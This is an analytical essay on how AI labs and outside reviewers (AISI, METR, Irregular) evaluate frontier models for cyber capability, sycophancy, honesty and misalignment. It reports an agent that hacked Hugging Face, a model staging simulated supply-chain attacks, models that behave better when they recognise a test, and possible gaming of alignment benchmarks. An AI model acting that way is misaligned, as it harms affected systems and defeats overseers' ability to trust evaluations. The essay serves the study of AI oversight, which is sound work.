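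Companies sometimes slow down for safety reasons. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would slow its model development after an agent it was testing hacked Hugging Face, according to *X-Risk Weekly* (X-Risk Daily, 2026). The same source reported that the company had delayed a model release and cited a safety review. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed their reinforcement learning after a wave of such incidents. Real accidents seem to have prompted these decisions, rather than a test score that crossed a threshold.

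### An outside test of OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI rates a model Critical, its highest threshold for hacking, if the model meets either of two criteria. The first is that it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and write working attacks on them without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. It launched the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026 with a Critical rating.

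The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, then published a test that bears on the second route. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network in which the institute had planted no deliberate way in. It took five months to build, with help from a security firm, and the country's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

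| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models. The evidence is strong because the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools instead of following a prepared path. However, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended.

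There is less support for the first route, though OpenAI's definition requires only one. Irregular, a security company, tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's success rate on "Hard" challenges was 39%, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any "Elite" challenges.

Whether OpenAI should have released the model depends on how well its safeguards worked, as well as on the rating. Under the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI had to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. AISI ran its test with the cyber safeguards switched off, which is the right way to find out what a model can do, but the result can't show whether the public version is safe to use. The test therefore didn't provide an independent check of OpenAI's judgement of its own safeguards, the part of the decision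 that most needed one.

A threshold for ability also doesn't cover how readily a model uses that ability. In an earlier set of AISI simulations, GPT-6 Astra invented identities and inserted malicious code into simulated open-source projects. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, reports that no real systems were involved. OpenAI's definition of Critical would treat two models the same if they were equally good at such attacks, even if one carried them out much more often.

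### Sycophancy after GPT-4o

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, reported a score for sycophancy. Staff had the models respond to conversations resembling real use, then scored each response for how sycophantic it was, with lower scores being better.

| Model | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o (latest version) | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, main model | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, reasoning model | 0.040 |

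The main model's sycophancy score was 64% lower than GPT-4o's. In early A/B tests, sycophancy in a random sample of real answers fell by a similar amount, 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. The similar results are good evidence that the improvement extended beyond the test questions.

But OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5, so the test measured much the same thing the model had been trained on. If the scoring method detects extravagant praise but misses a subtler habit, such as leaving out the strongest objection to a user's plan, training would remove only the praise, and the score would fall further than the sycophancy. The A/B result doesn't rule this out if OpenAI used the same method to score the real conversations. Ratings by people who had no part in building the training signal would be a better check.

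In October 2025 OpenAI reported progress on a related problem, users' emotional reliance on the chatbot. An updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 97% of difficult test conversations, compared with 50% for the previous version. OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to the standard safety tests for future models.

When a test is standard, staff will see the result, but they can still release a model that does badly on it. The GPT-5 system card gives no pass mark for sycophancy, and the 2025 Preparedness Framework tracks only biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. The best public evidence that sycophancy can block a launch is still the promise OpenAI made after withdrawing HH. A company could make such a promise checkable by publishing a limit before the test. For example, it could say that no new model may score worse than the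 one it replaces.

### Safety scores that rise with ability

Even a pass mark helps little if models reach it simply by becoming more capable. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues, tested how often this happens. It combined each model's scores on ordinary benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning into one number, weighted to best capture the differences between models, and calculated how closely each safety benchmark followed that number. Many followed it closely, including TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often answer with a popular misconception. A model that knows more facts will do better on TruthfulQA even if it is no more honest.

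*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tried to measure honesty separately from accuracy. It first asked a model neutral questions to find out what it believed, then pressured it to say something else, and counted an answer as a lie only if it contradicted that belief. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. A developer that used TruthfulQA as its honesty test could therefore have reported steady progress while its models remained just as likely to lie.

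A safety measure that correlates with ability can still be useful. People who ask for medical advice benefit when a model makes fewer mistakes, whatever the reason for the improvement. But the correlation matters when a company presents the score as a result of its safety work, or requires a score for release that every larger model will meet anyway.

### When a model recognises the test

A model can also get a good safety score because it realises it is being tested. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, found that models were less likely to secretly take forbidden actions when they believed they were being evaluated.

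Models seem to be recognizing tests more often. During automated audits, Anthropic has an AI investigator examine its models' internal activity, and another model scores how far the belief "this is a test" influenced a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 scored in the upper part of the scale in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, but adds that the system card's confusing wording leaves the true frequency unclear.

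To judge how much to distrust an audit result, a company needs to know which tests the model recognises, as well as how often it recognises them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of its audits, recognises 43% of them as tests, and never misbehaves in the ones it recognises. Its rate of misbehaviour in the other 57% is then 1% divided by 0.57, or about 1.8%, which is worse but not alarming. But this assumes that the model recognises all kinds of tests equally often, and the most tempting scenarios are probably also the most artificial and therefore the easiest to recognise.

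In another invented example, an audit has 1,000 conversations, and 100 of them offer a chance to do something seriously wrong. The model would take 10% of those chances if it thought they were real. But it recognises 90 of the 100 as tests and behaves well in them, so the auditors see one bad case instead of ten. If it recognises none of the other 900 conversations as tests, its overall recognition rate is only 9%, yet the audit understates the danger tenfold.

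Test recognition could also make an audit overstate misbehaviour, because a model that thinks a situation is fictional may do things it would never do to a real person. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives hardly any estimate of the effect's direction or size for Mythos 5.2. Researchers can estimate the effect by suppressing the internal signals linked to test recognition and running the audit again. When Anthropic did this for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, some misbehaviour became more common.

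Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation of its case that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. Cotra argues that outsiders can hardly tell whether training has made models safer or taught them to game the alignment benchmarks. A model's written reasoning could help distinguish the two, but only if training hasn't shaped the reasoning too. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the August report, lists as one of the problems that this reasoning was exposed to grading during training.

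### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's safety arguments several times since 2025. It has mostly agreed with the conclusions but criticised the evidence for them.

In its first review, METR (2025) agreed that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a low risk of catastrophic sabotage. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory be reasoning in misaligned ways that Anthropic's tests would miss, but considered this unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

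In its next report, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of staff about what the model could do. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". If 18% of a company's researchers believed that a model could do their job, there would still be a 5% chance that none of the 15 people surveyed did. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had only the report.

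The August report covered February to July 2026 and raised Anthropic's rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this assessment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

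This agreement is uncomfortable for a company that is trying to make its models more capable. If limited ability is the main reason the risk is low, each new model weakens the argument. Somebody has to measure ability well enough to notice when the argument no longer holds, and that is becoming difficult. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. It judged, based partly on earlier trends and a little information from Anthropic, that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had also stopped distinguishing between strong models.

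A threshold is hard to apply in that situation. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These judgments are compatible, because an early warning should come before the danger. But the warning is much less useful if the company and its reviewer can still disagree more than three months later about whether the threshold was crossed.

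The same commentary also mentions an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that filters dangerous content. After Anthropic noticed the gap, it lowered its assessment of how well it had protected against known chemical and biological weapons. A test before launch would not necessarily have found the gap, because a safeguard can work on the day of release and fail later.

### What the reviewers could see

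These reviewers had very different amounts of access. For Mythos 5, METR could send the model tasks and received a small amount of additional information from the company. Jurkovic and colleagues saw only Anthropic's internal version of the August report, but it included examples missing from the public version, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have concluded. Apart from such added detail, a reviewer who reads only a company's account of its own controls is in much the same position as Power's auditors, who checked records because they couldn't observe the work directly.

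Access can also make a favourable result more believable. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it asked OpenAI to fill in a checklist about how the model had been trained and tested. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that the answers made METR more confident that the measured abilities were not misleading. Early in 2026, METR ran a pilot study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from the exceptions it notes.

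Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review but did neither. It changed the terms for later work. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff now have almost the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and that the company can't veto publication of their risk analysis.

A company can remove confidential details from an outside assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, used extensive internal data to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster, which is a safety concern as well as a commercial one. METR could publish its overall conclusions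 freely, and it listed which kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But it wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's choice between them.

Timing limits the reviews too. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, shortly before launch, and published the results about two weeks after launch. METR's reviews of the August report appeared in October and November and covered models that Anthropic had by mid-July. Reviews published this late can no longer stop the release of the model they examined, though they can still change how the company handles its next one.
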